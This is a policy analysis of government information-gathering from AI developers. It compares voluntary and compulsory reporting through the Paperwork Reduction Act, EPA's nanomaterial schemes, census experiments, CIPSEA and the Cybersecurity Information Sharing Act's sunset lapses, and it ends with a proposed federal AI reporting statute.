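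An approved form carries a control number. If the number is missing or out of date, or the agency has not told people that they may ignore a form without one, the government cannot punish them for failing to answer. A company can raise this as a complete defence at any stage, including in court. The defence does not apply where a statute itself imposes the duty, as tax law does with tax returns. Section 705 of the DPA empowers the government to demand information but does not require AI developers to file anything, so they could probably use the defence against an unapproved BIS survey. They probably could not use it if Congress wrote the reporting duty into a statute.

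Agencies often let approvals lapse. OMB's *FY 2023 PRA Violations* (2024) counts 334 violations in one year, of which 290 were expired approvals and 44 were forms in use without a control number. Timely renewal matters for an agency with a weak fine, like the DPA's, because a lapse would leave it unable to impose even that.

These rules also meant that Raimondo's threat would have taken longer to carry out than it sounded. BIS had clearance only for a voluntary form, and an agency needs new approval from OMB to make a substantive change to a form. Making the same questions compulsory would almost certainly have been a substantive change. BIS could have asked for emergency clearance again, but it could not have fined companies for ignoring the first request.

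### Nine developers, or one to fifteen

The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when a government agency requests information from ten or more respondents. The count covers everyone who receives the questions within 12 months, including separately incorporated subsidiaries to which a company can be expected to forward them. A request to nine AI developers would therefore reach the threshold if one of them passed the form to a subsidiary that runs its data centres.

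The Act may still apply if the nine companies make up most of the industry, because the regulation presumes that questions sent to "all or a substantial majority of an industry" involve ten or more persons. An agency might rebut the presumption by showing that it wrote to only nine, or argue that the industry includes hundreds of smaller AI companies. OMB decides whether the Act applies.

| What the government does | Does it need clearance? |
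|---|---|
| Writes to one developer | No |
| Sends identical questions to nine developers in a much larger industry | Probably not, if no subsidiaries or later recipients bring the total to ten |
| Sends identical questions to nine developers that make up most of the industry | Presumably yes |
| Sends identical questions to between ten and 15 developers | Yes |
| Issues a general regulation that covers between one and 15 developers | Yes |

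The last row describes BIS's AI proposal. A reporting duty in a rule of general applicability counts as involving ten or more persons, so BIS would have needed clearance even if only one company had crossed the threshold.

An agency could avoid the Act's requirements by asking each developer different questions, but the answers would then be hard to compare. The Act exempts intelligence activities and investigations of a particular company, but not investigations of a whole industry. Getting clearance is the safer choice for a compulsory survey of nine developers, because a company that refused to answer could otherwise argue that the survey was unlawful.

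A small group also makes it harder to publish results. The department could release the median inventory of many chip buyers without revealing any one buyer's figure. With nine developers, the median is one company's actual figure, and people in the industry might well guess which company it belongs to.

### Threat or goodwill?

Companies had refused to share data for months, but nearly all the major producers filed something after Raimondo threatened to use the DPA. This is the best evidence that the threat worked. At about the same time, however, companies were given a standard form and a deadline, their chief executives made personal promises to Raimondo, and the department let them leave out customers' names. Any of these changes could also have persuaded a reluctant company.

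Many companies also had reasons to cooperate. Carmakers were losing sales and wanted the shortage to end. TSMC said a clearer view of demand was the way to avoid future shortages. Chipmakers hoping for a share of the $52 billion had an interest in staying on good terms with the department. By 21 October, four weeks after Raimondo's threat but before her calls, Intel, General Motors, Infineon and SK Hynix had indicated that they would be very forthcoming, according to the department.

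She made the threat publicly to the whole industry, so no company received the request without it. This makes it impossible to tell how much of the compliance was due to the threat and how much to goodwill. Despite the threat, TSMC and Samsung withheld their customers' names, which the department wanted but did not force them to provide.

AI developers would probably have less reason to volunteer. A chip buyer that described its shortages might get more chips, but a developer that reports its next training run reveals a commercial secret and may invite closer regulation. Without a credible threat, fewer developers would therefore probably answer a similar request than the 2021 response suggests.

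## Nanomaterials and census forms: voluntary and compulsory answers compared

We can learn more about what compulsion achieves from governments that have asked similar questions both with and without a legal duty to answer than from the chip request of 2021. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to volunteer information about nanomaterials in 2008, then required it under a rule issued in 2017. The United States and Canada each tried a voluntary version of a compulsory household survey.

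### The voluntary nanomaterials schemes

Nanomaterials contain particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). At that size a familiar substance can behave differently, and gold, for example, can look red or purple. Manufacturers put nanomaterials in paints, electronics and sports equipment, but in 2008 regulators knew little about which ones were on sale or whether they were harmful. American law requires a safety review of new chemicals, but EPA did not count a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as new.

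EPA opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008 with two tiers. In the basic tier, companies had six months to report what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards and uses, and how they controlled its risks. EPA supplied an optional form to make the answers consistent. Companies in the in-depth tier would plan new safety tests with the agency and sponsor them.

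EPA wrote to, telephoned or met more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. According to its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and associations had reported 91 materials by the July deadline. By 8 December, the basic tier had 29 participants and 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to report. Even if EPA had contacted all 29 participants, fewer than one in five of those it contacted took part. Only four companies joined the in-depth tier, and EPA concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials.

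To find gaps in the submissions, EPA compared them with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and a research centre's list of consumer products. It estimated that companies had left out about 90 percent of the materials probably on sale. The gap was smaller when EPA counted the underlying chemicals. Of 91 chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form, 28 appeared in the submissions, though companies had described only research versions of 13 of the 28.

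The 90 percent figure is rough because the two lists omitted some suppliers and included products that the chemicals law may not cover, such as cosmetics and pesticides. Even if half the materials in the comparison fell outside the law, companies would have reported only about a fifth of the rest.

Most submissions described a material's uses, its properties and the company's precautions, but very few contained studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. EPA had asked only for existing information, so it could not easily tell whether a company was withholding a study or had never done one.

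EPA nevertheless considered the programme a success, because it had learned a good deal in less than a year. The submissions also helped it identify several companies that should have filed compulsory notices for new chemicals, which gave other companies a reason to fear that a voluntary report could bring legal trouble. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), a press release from an advocacy group, treated the same results as a failure. The Fund's judgement is more convincing for a regulator that needed to know what was on the market.

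Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) had even less success with a voluntary reporting scheme launched in September 2006 and planned to run for two years. The minister, Lord Rooker, called it "critical" that as many organisations as possible take part (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*). By May 2008 Defra had received nine submissions, seven from industry and two from universities, with none in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total had reached 11 when EPA wrote its interim report. Defra had received 37 replies when it consulted on the scheme (Defra, 2009), more than three times the number of data submissions that followed.

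### The compulsory rule of 2017

EPA proposed a compulsory rule in 2015 and issued it in January 2017, eight years after the interim report. The agency relied on section 8(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets it demand the reports it "may reasonably require" from companies that make or process chemicals. After a delay, companies had until 14 August 2018 to report the materials they had recently handled, according to the National Law Review.

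Companies had to report each existing form of a nanomaterial once, and any new form at least 135 days before making it. If they decided to make a new form less than 135 days ahead, they had to report it within 30 days of deciding. AI developers could face the same arrangement, with one report on their current models and another before each large training run. The nanomaterial reports covered production volumes, methods, uses, workers' exposure and any health studies. Companies had to supply whatever they knew or could reasonably find out, but did not have to run new tests.

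Under EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), a company could claim any item on the form as confidential business information, but it had to support the claim with a statement that the chemicals law prescribes. If it kept a chemical's exact identity secret, EPA's filing system supplied a generic name for the public version. EPA promised to publish only non-confidential information and not to compile a public inventory of nanomaterials from the reports.

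EPA (2017) expected 165 manufacturers and 2,186 processors to send 3,129 reports in the first three years. By May 2025 it had received 90 notifications, only one of them in the previous year, according to an OECD document summarised in *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). If a notification is the same as a report, EPA received less than 3 percent of what it had expected, in more than twice the time. EPA later reduced its estimate to 16 respondents in total, partly because of the number of submissions it had received. It expected about five respondents and nine responses a year in its renewal request, *Consolidation of Certain Reporting and Recordkeeping Under Section 8*.

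The compulsory rule produced 90 notifications and the voluntary programme covered 123 materials, but these counts do not show that compulsion reduced reporting. Under the rule, companies did not have to repeat what they had volunteered in 2008 or had filed since 2005 for a new chemical, and Bergeson and Hutton put the number of those filings at almost 300. The rule also exempted companies with annual sales below $11 million and small quantities used only for research, which had made up much of the voluntary programme.

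The definition reduced the number further. A material counted only if its small size gave it new properties and the company made it that way partly for those properties, so each company had to judge its own purpose. It could also be hard to tell whether two versions needed separate reports. They did if they differed in shape or coating. Otherwise, they needed separate reports only if the company had changed its process in order to alter the material, and if the average particle size and at least one of four surface properties each differed by more than seven standard deviations, a measure of how much repeated measurements vary.

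The shortfall may come partly from companies that broke the rule and partly from a poor forecast. EPA had no complete list of nanomaterial makers, so it could not easily tell a company that was exempt from one that had ignored the law. The rule shows that a legal duty to report yields little if the regulator can't identify who owes a report. A compute threshold avoids part of this problem, because a developer can compare its training compute with the threshold, but officials still need a way to notice a developer that doesn't report.

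### What happened when household surveys became voluntary

Statistical agencies have measured the effect of compulsion more precisely, because they can ask large random samples the same questions. The law requires households to answer the American Community Survey, which asks about income, work and housing. The Census Bureau tested a voluntary version in March and April 2003 at the request of Congress. In 2011, Canada replaced its compulsory long census form with a voluntary National Household Survey.

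| | United States, 2003 | Canada, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A two-month test, compared with the compulsory survey | A nationwide voluntary survey in place of a compulsory one |
| Response | Postal response fell by more than 20 percentage points, and overall response by about 4 | About 69 percent of households answered, compared with about 94 percent in 2006 |
| Cost | At least $59.2 million more a year to keep the same precision | C$30 million extra in the government's budget |
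| Weakness in the results | Less reliable figures for small groups and for areas with low response | No published results for 1,128 of 4,567 municipalities |

The two American response figures differ so much because the Census Bureau telephoned households that had not returned the postal form, then visited a sample of those it still had not reached. This recovered most of the missing responses, but interviews cost far more than postage. People who answered the voluntary version skipped about as many questions as people who had to answer. Compulsion therefore affected whether households took part much more than how fully they answered.

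Canada tried to make up for refusals by asking more people. It sent the voluntary survey to about one household in three, up from one in five for the compulsory form. At the response rates in the table, about 23 percent of all households answered the voluntary survey and about 19 percent the compulsory form. Statistics Canada, the national statistical agency, therefore had more completed forms, but the results were less reliable. It warned that comparing the survey's low-income figures with earlier censuses showed a markedly different trend from the one in tax records and other surveys.

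A new government restored the compulsory form for 2016, and about 98 percent of households that received it answered. Participation fell when the legal duty to answer ended and recovered when it returned, which is strong evidence that the duty increased participation. Publicity about the dispute may also have raised the 2016 rate, since many Canadians were pleased to have the census back.

### Non-response bias

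A larger sample could not repair the Canadian survey because the households that refused differed from those that answered. Statisticians call the resulting error non-response bias. The error in an average depends on how many people are silent and how different they are:

**error = share who are silent × (average of those who answer − average of the silent)**

Suppose a government asks 12 AI developers how much compute they used for their largest model. Eight answer, each reporting 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The other four, which used 10^27 FLOP each, don't answer. The government has heard from two thirds of the companies but knows about only 29 percent of the compute, because the eight used 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in total and the four used 4 × 10^27.

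The average among the eight is 2 × 10^26, while the true average is about 4.7 × 10^26. The formula gives the same gap, since a third of the difference between 2 × 10^26 and 10^27 is about 2.7 × 10^26. Officials would also believe the industry's largest model was a fifth of its real size.

The trend could mislead them even more. If the four companies began answering a year later and nobody had trained a larger model, the reported total would rise from 1.6 × 10^27 to 5.6 × 10^27. This 3.5-fold increase would come entirely from better reporting, but it would be close to the real growth in training compute in recent years.

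This pattern is likely among AI developers, because the companies that probably used the most compute disclosed the least in their voluntary publications. Officials can reduce the bias if they have other information about the silent companies. Suppose independent researchers estimate that the four silent companies used 5 × 10^26 each, half the true amount. Adding those estimates to the eight answers would bring the total to 3.6 × 10^27, or 64 percent of the true figure. Statistics Canada had similar help in 2011, because a short census form with basic questions stayed compulsory and provided some information about the households that had ignored the longer survey.

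### A promise not to use the answers

A use limitation can also encourage honest answers. The main American law that imposes one is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and later re-enacted with changes. An agency that collects information under a CIPSEA pledge may use it only for statistical purposes, meaning to describe or analyse groups without identifying anyone in them. The law forbids using a company's answer, without its consent, in any regulatory, enforcement or court action that affects it. It also exempts identifiable answers from FOIA requests. An official who wilfully discloses them can face five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

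CIPSEA's confidentiality protection is much stronger than the Defense Production Act's ban on disclosure. A developer could tell a statistical agency that its model weights were poorly secured without giving a regulator evidence for a fine. CIPSEA does not require anyone to answer, but an agency can combine similar protection with a legal duty to answer. The Census Bureau does so in its economic census of American businesses, under its own confidentiality law.

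Even a strict promise of confidentiality can fail to cover the copies that respondents keep. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission could demand the copies of census forms that a company had kept in its own files. Congress protected such copies the next year. An AI survey would need equally clear protection for developers' copies, or their lawyers would advise them to write as little as possible.

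The drawback is that the government can't act on what it learns. If a developer reported the theft of its most capable model, the statisticians could not name the company to security agencies without its consent. They also could not tell a regulator that a developer had crossed a compute threshold without filing the required notice. The regulator could ask the developer directly under its own powers, but the statisticians could not tell it there was a reason to ask.

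CIPSEA also limits what the agency can publish, because an answer counts as identifiable if a reader could reasonably infer who gave it. If two of the 12 developers accounted for almost all the compute, each could subtract its own figure from the published total and closely estimate the other's. The agency might have to publish a broad range or nothing.

It is unknown how much more candid companies would be under the promise. The American test of 2003 doesn't help answer this, because it varied the duty to answer and not the protection of the answers. The promise would probably help most with questions about security failures and near misses, where an honest answer is most dangerous to the company. It would help less with training compute, which ordinary confidentiality already keeps from competitors. A government could sensibly use CIPSEA to collect figures on the industry's growth, but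 warnings of a particular training run and reports of a theft need to go through a separate channel to officials who are allowed to respond.

### From households and chemical firms to a dozen developers

Household surveys are good evidence that a legal duty increases participation, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to how AI developers would respond. A household that ignores a form usually wants to save time or protect its privacy, whereas a developer may want to protect the plan for its next product. With 12 companies, each refusal lowers the response rate by about eight percentage points, and if one of the four largest in the example refused, 18 percent of the compute would go unreported. Statisticians can estimate a missing household's answers from those of similar households, but they have no good substitute for the largest developer's answers.

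A voluntary request is also easier to manage with only a dozen companies. Officials know their names, can telephone every chief executive and can see at once who has not replied. In 2003 persistent follow-up obtained answers from most of the American households that had not returned the form, and following up with 12 companies would cost very little. Refusing may also embarrass a famous company that wants government contracts. EPA had none of these advantages, because it did not know who all the manufacturers were and few customers would have noticed which ones did not take part.

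The chemical companies are a better guide to what AI developers would report. Like AI developers, they had trade secrets to protect and a regulator that might act on bad news, and they described their precautions far more readily than their products' hazards. So even if every developer took part, officials could still lack the information they most need.

The two tiers of EPA's programme also suggest that participation depends on what is requested. Twenty-nine participants sent in information they already had, but only four companies agreed to produce more. Developers already know their training compute, so reporting it voluntarily would take almost no work, though it would still mean revealing a secret. Running new safety tests would take much more work, and the chemical companies' response gives little reason to expect many volunteers.

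## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act and its sunset clause

A government that wants companies to volunteer information can reduce the legal risk of providing it. Congress tried this with data about cyberattacks in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which it set to expire after ten years. The Act has since lapsed twice, so it offers evidence on how legal protection and expiry dates affect voluntary reporting.

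The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical signs of an attack, and "defensive measures", which detect or block one. Suppose a bank finds that thieves have built a copy of its login page. If the bank shares the fake page's address, other banks can block it at once. But the bank's lawyers may fear that a customer will sue, that talking to rival banks will look like collusion, that a journalist will obtain the information it shared, or that a regulator will treat that information as proof of poor security.

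### What the Act protects

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, addresses each of these fears. Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing an indicator as the Act prescribes. For reports to the federal government, that generally means using a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system. Competitors may exchange indicators and help each other stop attacks without violating antitrust law. A company that shares an indicator keeps any legal privilege and trade secret protection it had. Agencies must also withhold the information from the public "without discretion", which is firmer than FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information.

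The Act also bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. Officials may still use indicators to prosecute certain crimes, such as identity fraud and espionage, and to inform new cybersecurity rules. The bank's regulator therefore could not cite the bank's own report in a case about weak security, but it could use many banks' reports to write a better rule. Officials can also use a report to warn other potential victims, which statisticians bound by CIPSEA cannot do.

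An AI developer could use the Act to share signs that someone was trying to steal its model weights. The developer's training compute and safety test results are not cyber threat indicators, so the Act would not protect them. The Act also does not require anyone to share information.

### What the audits found

In 2016 DHS created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes indicators between participants' computers in real time. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, also the Act's acronym) runs it. The Act required inspectors general to review information sharing every two years. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for AIS participation and volume.

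| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The volume of data did not track participation because it depended on one or two large contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributes the agency's withdrawal to security concerns. The volume recovered in 2024, mainly because a cybersecurity company joined that March.

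That company supplied about 8.8 million items, which made up 89 percent of one of the service's two main collections and 83 percent of the other. Without them, the 2024 total would have risen 38 percent from the previous year, to about 1.5 million, instead of nearly tenfold. The total may also count many items twice, because the company added more than 4 million to each collection.

Sharing more data did not necessarily make it more useful. After reviewing 2017 and 2018, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) recommended improving the quality of the information, but two years later it found limited progress (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2022). Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the later finding that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". By 2025, participants were telling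 the agency that sorting the information was a bigger problem than its volume. A hospital, for example, wants to know about attacks on hospitals, and its security equipment may hold only a limited number of indicators. The agency now scores each item so that participants can filter what they receive.

The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on inadequate outreach. Agency officials described other obstacles to sharing between federal bodies, including a lack of dedicated money and staff, commercial security products that did not support the service's data format, and reluctance to send incident data over an automatic connection. Some agencies would share only with other agencies, or only within their own sector.

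Fear of lawsuits is not on this list, which suggests that the Act had largely dealt with it. But the Act offered the same protections in 2020, when 304 organisations took part, as in 2024, when 105 did, so the protections were not enough to keep companies participating, though they may have been necessary to get them to join.

The inspector general also asked 135 participants what they thought of the service. Ten replied, none of them federal, and the participants interviewed called it useful. Because so few replied, non-response bias makes this weak evidence of satisfaction. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

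AIS is only one channel. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) lists many others, including emails, briefings and programmes for particular industries. Some of the decline may reflect organisations moving to these other channels. The report concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024, but most of the improvement in AIS came from a single company.

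### Two lapses and three extensions

In May 2025 a coalition of 52 industry organisations urged Congress to renew the Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, objected to extending it unchanged, and in September he cancelled a meeting on his own bill for a two-year extension (Nossaman, *Critical Cybersecurity Authorities Expire*, 2025). Congress also failed to agree on government funding, so the Act expired at the end of 30 September, just as a shutdown began.

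The lapse lasted six weeks. On 12 November the law that reopened the government extended the Act to 30 January 2026 without changing its other provisions, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The Act then lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February President Trump signed a spending law that extended it to 30 September 2026, retroactive to the original expiry date (Brown, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). The stopgap law of September 2026, which also extended the Defense Production Act, moved the expiry date to 11 December.

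On 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House had included a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, along with a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its version. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with less than four weeks left before the Act's next expiry.

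The government has meanwhile started new projects that rely on the Act. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry associations as saying that Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, "depends on the protections CISA 2015 provides". A bank deciding in September whether to join knew those protections would last about ten more weeks.

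### Did companies stop sharing?

Before the Act expired, many people predicted that sharing would fall. *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (Daniel, 2025) predicted "a considerable blow" to cybersecurity. Officials at the cybersecurity agency told the inspector general that the volume of AIS data would probably drop. Even after the first lapse, the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) still described what "may" happen if the Act expired, including a possible collapse of the market for cybersecurity services between companies.

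Accounts conflict on how the lapse affected information sharing. About a month into it, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the agency, said that sharing was "holding steady" (The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025)). Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also judged that the practical effect "appears to have been limited". But an opinion piece on CyberScoop, citing "preliminary data" from unnamed groups and federal partners, claimed that the volume of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70 percent. It also claimed that some industry groups were sending alerts a day or two late.

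None of this is a published measurement that outsiders can check. Andersen had an interest in reporting that his agency's partners had stayed loyal, while the opinion piece was warning of the dangers of the lapse. Both claims could be true, because if the company that supplied most of the AIS data in 2024 had paused its contributions, volume would have fallen by about 86 percent even with everyone else carrying on as before. The absence of federal staff during the shutdown, as well as the missing legal protection, could also have caused a fall in October.

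The agency could settle much of this by publishing monthly counts of items and contributors from AIS. Even good figures would be weak evidence of how companies would respond to a permanent expiry. Many companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act, and DHS kept the platform running, as Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported. A company could sensibly keep sharing for six weeks under those conditions and still stop if Congress abandoned the law.

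### Ways for a reporting duty to end

A legislature can write an end date into a law, as Congress did here, but it has other ways to limit a reporting duty.

| What ends the duty | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The 2015 Act | Lawmakers choose it years before they know what they will need |
| An event | A duty that ends once officials can verify compute independently | Someone must decide whether the event has happened |
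| A decision after a mandatory review | California's yearly review of its definition of a frontier model | The legislature can ignore the recommendation |
| A company's exit from coverage | Seven quarterly statements of inactivity under the proposed BIS rule | The regulator may not notice a company that leaves wrongly |

Under a review clause, unlike a true sunset, the law continues if the legislature does nothing. An exit rule spares inactive companies paperwork but leaves the law in force for active ones, which continue to report data.

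If lawmakers do choose an expiry date, the time of year matters. The 2015 Act was originally due to expire on the last day of the federal fiscal year, which tied its renewal to government funding and exposed it to a shutdown unrelated to cybersecurity. An expiry in March or April would have separated the two decisions.

### The case for sunset clauses

Legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2015) that temporary and experimental laws suit new technologies, because lawmakers must act before they understand the effects and can then correct the law as they learn. The argument fits AI well, since a compute threshold can become outdated within a few years, but a long sunset does little to solve that problem. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would rise about a million-fold in ten years. Even the nine-year sunset proposed for a federal AI law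 would come far too late to correct a threshold.

The 2015 Act also shows that a sunset clause does not guarantee that Congress will update a law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act's definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control systems or devices such as home routers, which attackers now target, and do not specifically address AI. By May 2026, Congress had extended the Act twice without filling these gaps. When Congress is short of time, it finds extending a deadline easier than negotiating new definitions.

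A sunset can also make a law easier to pass. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) explains that lawmakers who doubt a policy may accept it for a limited period, then reconsider it with better information. In 2015 the main doubts about the Act concerned privacy. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent reviews by inspectors general have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act, so lawmakers had the evidence they needed to settle the privacy question. But the dispute that blocked renewal was about free speech, which Senator Paul wanted the new law to address.

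The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says lawmakers included the sunset to spur debate in Congress. Ranchordás also stresses evaluation, since a legislature that does not know how a law has worked gains little from a chance to reconsider it. The evaluations of this Act were poorly timed. The DHS inspector general published the last audit before the deadline on 26 September 2025, four days before the Act was due to expire. The joint report by all the inspectors general followed in December. The agency expected to finish its own study of whether AIS was worth its cost by June 2026, nine months after the deadline. An evaluation due a year before expiry would have given Congress time to use its findings.

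### The case against

The most direct harm from a lapse in a reporting law is missing data. If a mandatory quarterly AI report stopped for six months while training compute grew fourfold a year, the industry's largest runs could double in size without officials seeing the change. Congress could later order companies to file the missing reports, much as it restored the 2015 Act's protections retroactively. Those reports would fill the gap in the data, but they would come too late to give officials advance notice of training runs that had already finished.

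Each expiry date is also a chance to bargain. Rebecca Kysar, writing about temporary tax provisions in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), argues that they make interest groups lobby repeatedly for the same benefit. The business associations' repeated letters about the 2015 Act fit that description. A defender of sunsets could reply that bargaining is the purpose, because a critic of government power such as Senator Paul would otherwise have little hope of changing an established law. By November 2026, however, critics had not obtained the changes they wanted, and companies still lacked a stable law.

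Companies may also wait for a law to expire. A developer that owes a report in the last month of a compulsory scheme can ask for more time and hope the duty lapses. Lawmakers can prevent this by stating that duties arising before the expiry date remain enforceable afterwards. This is harder to solve under a voluntary scheme, because no one can compel a company to sign an agreement and install equipment for ten weeks of protection.

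*Sunset Clauses and Experimental Regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) argues that temporary laws need not undermine legal certainty. A company that knows a law will last five years can plan for it, perhaps better than for a permanent law that the legislature might amend at any time. This holds only if the legislature decides well before the expiry date whether to renew the law. Companies covered by the 2015 Act have faced four different expiry dates in 15 months, and twice Congress acted only after the date had passed.

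### Data the government already holds

The U.S. Code's *Effective period* (2019) keeps the 2015 Act's provisions in effect for authorised actions taken, and information obtained, before the expiry date. The bans on public disclosure and regulatory use therefore still cover companies' old reports after the Act expires.

Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) explained after the first expiry that the rule does not protect information shared later. Suppose a company reported an attack on 29 September and sent a correction on 2 October. The report had permanent protection, but the correction had none under the Act until Congress restored it retroactively. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised against sending the correction, even though the original report was wrong.

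For indicators that contain personal information, the Act requires guidelines that specifically limit how long officials may keep them and a process for destroying details unrelated to the Act's purposes. An AI reporting law would need similar limits for company secrets, even if those secrets stay confidential. A description of how a developer guards its weights is dangerous if it leaks and loses its value to the government as the defences change, so a law could order its destruction two or three years after filing. Compute totals are less sensitive once a model is old, and historians and forecasters would want them, so the government could keep them permanently under the confidentiality terms that applied when companies filed them.

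Destroying everything on the expiry date would reassure companies most, but it would be a mistake when Congress might renew the law six weeks later. A fixed grace period, perhaps a year, would avoid that.

### The compulsory law of 2022

Congress added mandatory reporting to voluntary sharing with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which ordered the cybersecurity agency to write a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents. The Congressional Research Service describes the two laws as complementary. The 2015 Act supports a continuous exchange of warnings in all directions, which may prevent attacks, while CIRCIA will give the government occasional reports about attacks that have already happened.

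Under CIRCIA, a company must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The U.S. Code exempts these reports from FOIA and state public-records laws, and filing one does not waive legal privilege. Companies that are required to report therefore receive some of the same protections as those that share information voluntarily under the 2015 Act.

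More than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, nobody has to file reports under it yet. The agency proposed its rule in April 2024 and faced complaints about the rule's scope, cost and overlap with other federal reporting duties. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date. AIS, by contrast, was running within about a year of the 2015 Act.

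The rule could matter to AI developers because it is due to cover most companies above the small-business limit in 16 sectors, including information technology, though the final text could still narrow that coverage. An intruder who copied a frontier model's weights would probably cause a serious enough loss of confidentiality to count as a substantial incident. If so, the developer would have to report the theft within three days even if nobody had been hurt, which California's law does not require. The rule will not require developers to report training compute, and its deadline, like California's, will not speed up reports from developers that are slow to notice an incident.

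## Proposals for a federal reporting statute

By December 2026, no federal law required AI developers to file regular reports on the models they were training. Congress could create that duty directly, so that officials would not have to argue that a defence production law covers AI safety. Members of Congress, developers and advocacy groups proposed several versions of such a law in 2026. One of the most detailed on reporting is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation. Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, links its timing to AI cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Super Intelligence Force was still shaping the government's relationship with developers when DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the framework in late October, in *Policy proposal would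 require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

The blueprint combines reporting with minimum federal safety standards and government inspection. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Only the last would have its own programme of regular confidential reports.

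### Who would have to report

The blueprint's duties would apply to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. California sets its threshold by revenue instead of spending, so a well-funded start-up with modest sales has few duties under its law. Under the blueprint, that start-up would have the same duties as Google.

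The two tests probably exclude much the same companies now. At the chip speed in the European Commission's example, 10^26 operations take about 57 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $113 million. But if the price of computing halves, the same run will cost about $57 million, and a company that does little other training will no longer be covered. The spending test would therefore narrow the law as computing gets cheaper, even though a model that costs less to train is no less capable.

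Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the regulator review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The safety standards and inspections would also cover models that a company uses only internally, because a model can become dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it.

### What the filings would contain

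Developers already use AI models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives three reasons for requiring them to report this. Faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner and outpace the regulator's review cycle. Human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so reporting will be harder to set up later. Nobody outside the companies has the evidence to tell whether automated research will accelerate out of control or stall.

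The group modeled its timetable on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, which require publicly traded companies to publish results every quarter and announce major events within days. AI developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research.

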